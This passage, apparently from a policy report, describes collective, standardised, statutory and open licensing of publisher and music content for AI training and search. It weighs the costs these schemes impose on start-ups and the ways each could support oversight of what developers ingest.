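In a collective licence, one organisation grants rights to the work of many owners and divides the money among them. A developer can then sign one contract instead of hundreds, which reduces the cost that hurts small companies most.

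The newest example is the Internet Licensing Collective, which Schwartz (2026), in *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage*, describes as non-profit and led by publishers. It launched with more than 3,000 media brands, according to *Yahoo Scout wird erster Kunde des Lizenzkollektivs ILC* (Seyfferth, 2026). Co-founder Doug Leeds would not reveal how much Yahoo, its first customer, pays, but told Guaglione that the fee is a percentage of revenue that rises as revenue grows. A newcomer would therefore pay a lower rate than an established company.

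The size of the burden is unclear. Mather Economics, a publishing analytics firm, estimated that collective licensing could pay publishers between 15% and 35% of AI companies' revenue. That would be $3 million to $7 million a year for the start-up in the earlier example and $10 billion to $24 billion for Anthropic. Mather serves publishers, and its estimate appeared on the day Yahoo's deal became public, so the figure is better read as an opening position in a negotiation than as a forecast. A fee set at the same share of revenue for every company would also be harder on one that has not yet made a profit.

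Yahoo's licence does create a record of how Yahoo uses publishers' content. The collective divides the fee according to how much content an AI product uses, in what way, and whether it credits the publisher (Guaglione). An article used only to check a fact may earn less than one whose details the product displays and credits. Yahoo therefore has to log these differences, and an overseer could get the results from one organisation instead of from 3,000 publishers. But the log covers answers in Yahoo's search engine, not model training.

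The British scheme is meant for AI training. The Copyright Licensing Agency, which already sells licences for copying from books, journals and magazines, is developing it with societies that represent authors and publishers. Kochetkov regards it as a partial answer to the weakness of individual opt-outs, since developers would pay through the collective. The societies already keep lists of authors and their works for distributing payments. An overseer could compare those lists with a developer's ingestion record if the licence required the developer to keep one.

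Sweden's music society STIM began offering a licence for AI training in September 2025. Its first customer was a start-up, Songfox, so at least one small company has been able to buy a licence from a large group of owners. Customers must use attribution software, initially supplied by Sureel, that estimates how much particular songs contributed to a generated one. STIM can use the estimates to divide the money, and they also provide a record of the music involved, though this record is hard to check.

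A collective that represents most owners can itself become a monopoly. In the United States, the two largest music performing rights societies, ASCAP and BMI, have operated since 1941 under court settlements that require them to license anyone who applies. If a society and an applicant cannot agree a price, a federal court sets it. Similar rules for data collectives would protect start-ups from being refused a licence or charged more than they can afford.

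### Machine-readable terms and common standards

The Internet Licensing Collective grew out of RSL (Really Simple Licensing), a standard that first appeared in September 2025. With RSL, a site's robots.txt file links to licence terms, such as free use with credit, a fee for each page copied, or a fee for each answer that uses the page. The terms can differ for search, retrieval and training. A start-up's crawler could read them automatically, so the start-up would not need a lawyer to find out what a website charges.

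If a developer saved the licence terms with each page, an overseer could check whether the website allowed training on the day the developer copied the page. The saved terms would not prove that the developer accepted them or paid, so the record would also need a receipt. They also would not prove that the website owned the material, since a pirate site can publish licence terms too.

Crawlers can also ignore the terms. Pachal cites the security company DataDome, which found that traffic from unwanted bots had grown by 124% in a year and scraping by 185%. Purcell mentions an analysis in which publishers that blocked all AI crawlers lost about 23% of their visits, while dishonest scrapers carried on. RSL would therefore lower costs mainly for developers that already intend to pay.

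Publishers are also trying to standardise the contracts. *The Guardian*, the *Financial Times*, *The Telegraph*, the BBC and Sky News launched the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights (SPUR) coalition in February 2026. More than 40 others had joined by October, including *The New York Times*, *The Economist* and *The Atlantic*, according to Tobitt. They want common standards for AI licences, and they do not want technology companies to set them alone.

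A standard contract would save small publishers and small developers much of the cost of drafting their own. It would also be the easiest place to add an ingestion record, an audit right and permission to show the contract to a regulator, because one group could write these terms for everybody. But SPUR's stated priority is fair payment, and its founders are large organisations. If they agreed on prices as well as terms, competition authorities might object, and start-ups could pay more.

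### Statutory licences

Under a statutory licence, the law lets anyone use certain works for a set fee without the owner's consent. This prevents exclusive deals and refusals, and every developer can see the price in advance. In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed such a system for AI training. Developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, and would pay a share of revenue to a central body once they commercialised the model. A start-up would therefore pay nothing while it was experimenting.

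The fee can come with strong record-keeping duties. Since 2021, streaming services in the United States have paid for songs under a blanket statutory licence. They report usage every month to the Mechanical Licensing Collective, which maintains a public database of songs and their owners. To qualify for an AI version of the licence, each developer could be required to report the works in its training data, whether the copies were scraped or delivered.

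The music system also shows how hard it is to identify owners. When it began, streaming services handed over about $424 million in royalties that they could not match to anyone. Forum posts and web pages mostly lack the registered writers and publishers that songs usually have, so an AI fund could collect a great deal of money that it had no good way to distribute.

The main disadvantage of compulsory licensing for oversight is that owners could no longer refuse a licence. Unless the statute allowed it, a publisher could not limit its archive to one named model, forbid a use it considered dangerous or withdraw when the developer broke a promise. Some authors would reject the idea at any price. The US Copyright Office thought compulsory licences premature. If voluntary licensing failed in a particular field, it preferred extended collective licensing, in which a collecting society can license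 the works of non-members but owners may opt out.

### Openly licensed data

Small developers can avoid these payments by training on material that is free for anyone to use. The Common Pile reports that two models with seven billion parameters, trained on its openly licensed text, performed about as well as Meta's first two generations of Llama at the same size. That is encouraging for a university, but those Llama models date from 2023 and were small even then. In June 2025 a Harvard project released nearly a million public-domain books. They contain 242 billion tokens, more than 20 times as much text as the ten-million-article archive in the earlier example. Most of the books are old, so a model trained only on them would know little about current medicine or software.

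Governments or foundations could fill some of these gaps by paying owners to release newer material under an open licence. Every developer could then use it without negotiating, and any overseer could search it. This would be expensive, because a publisher that released its archive to everyone could no longer sell it to developers for training.
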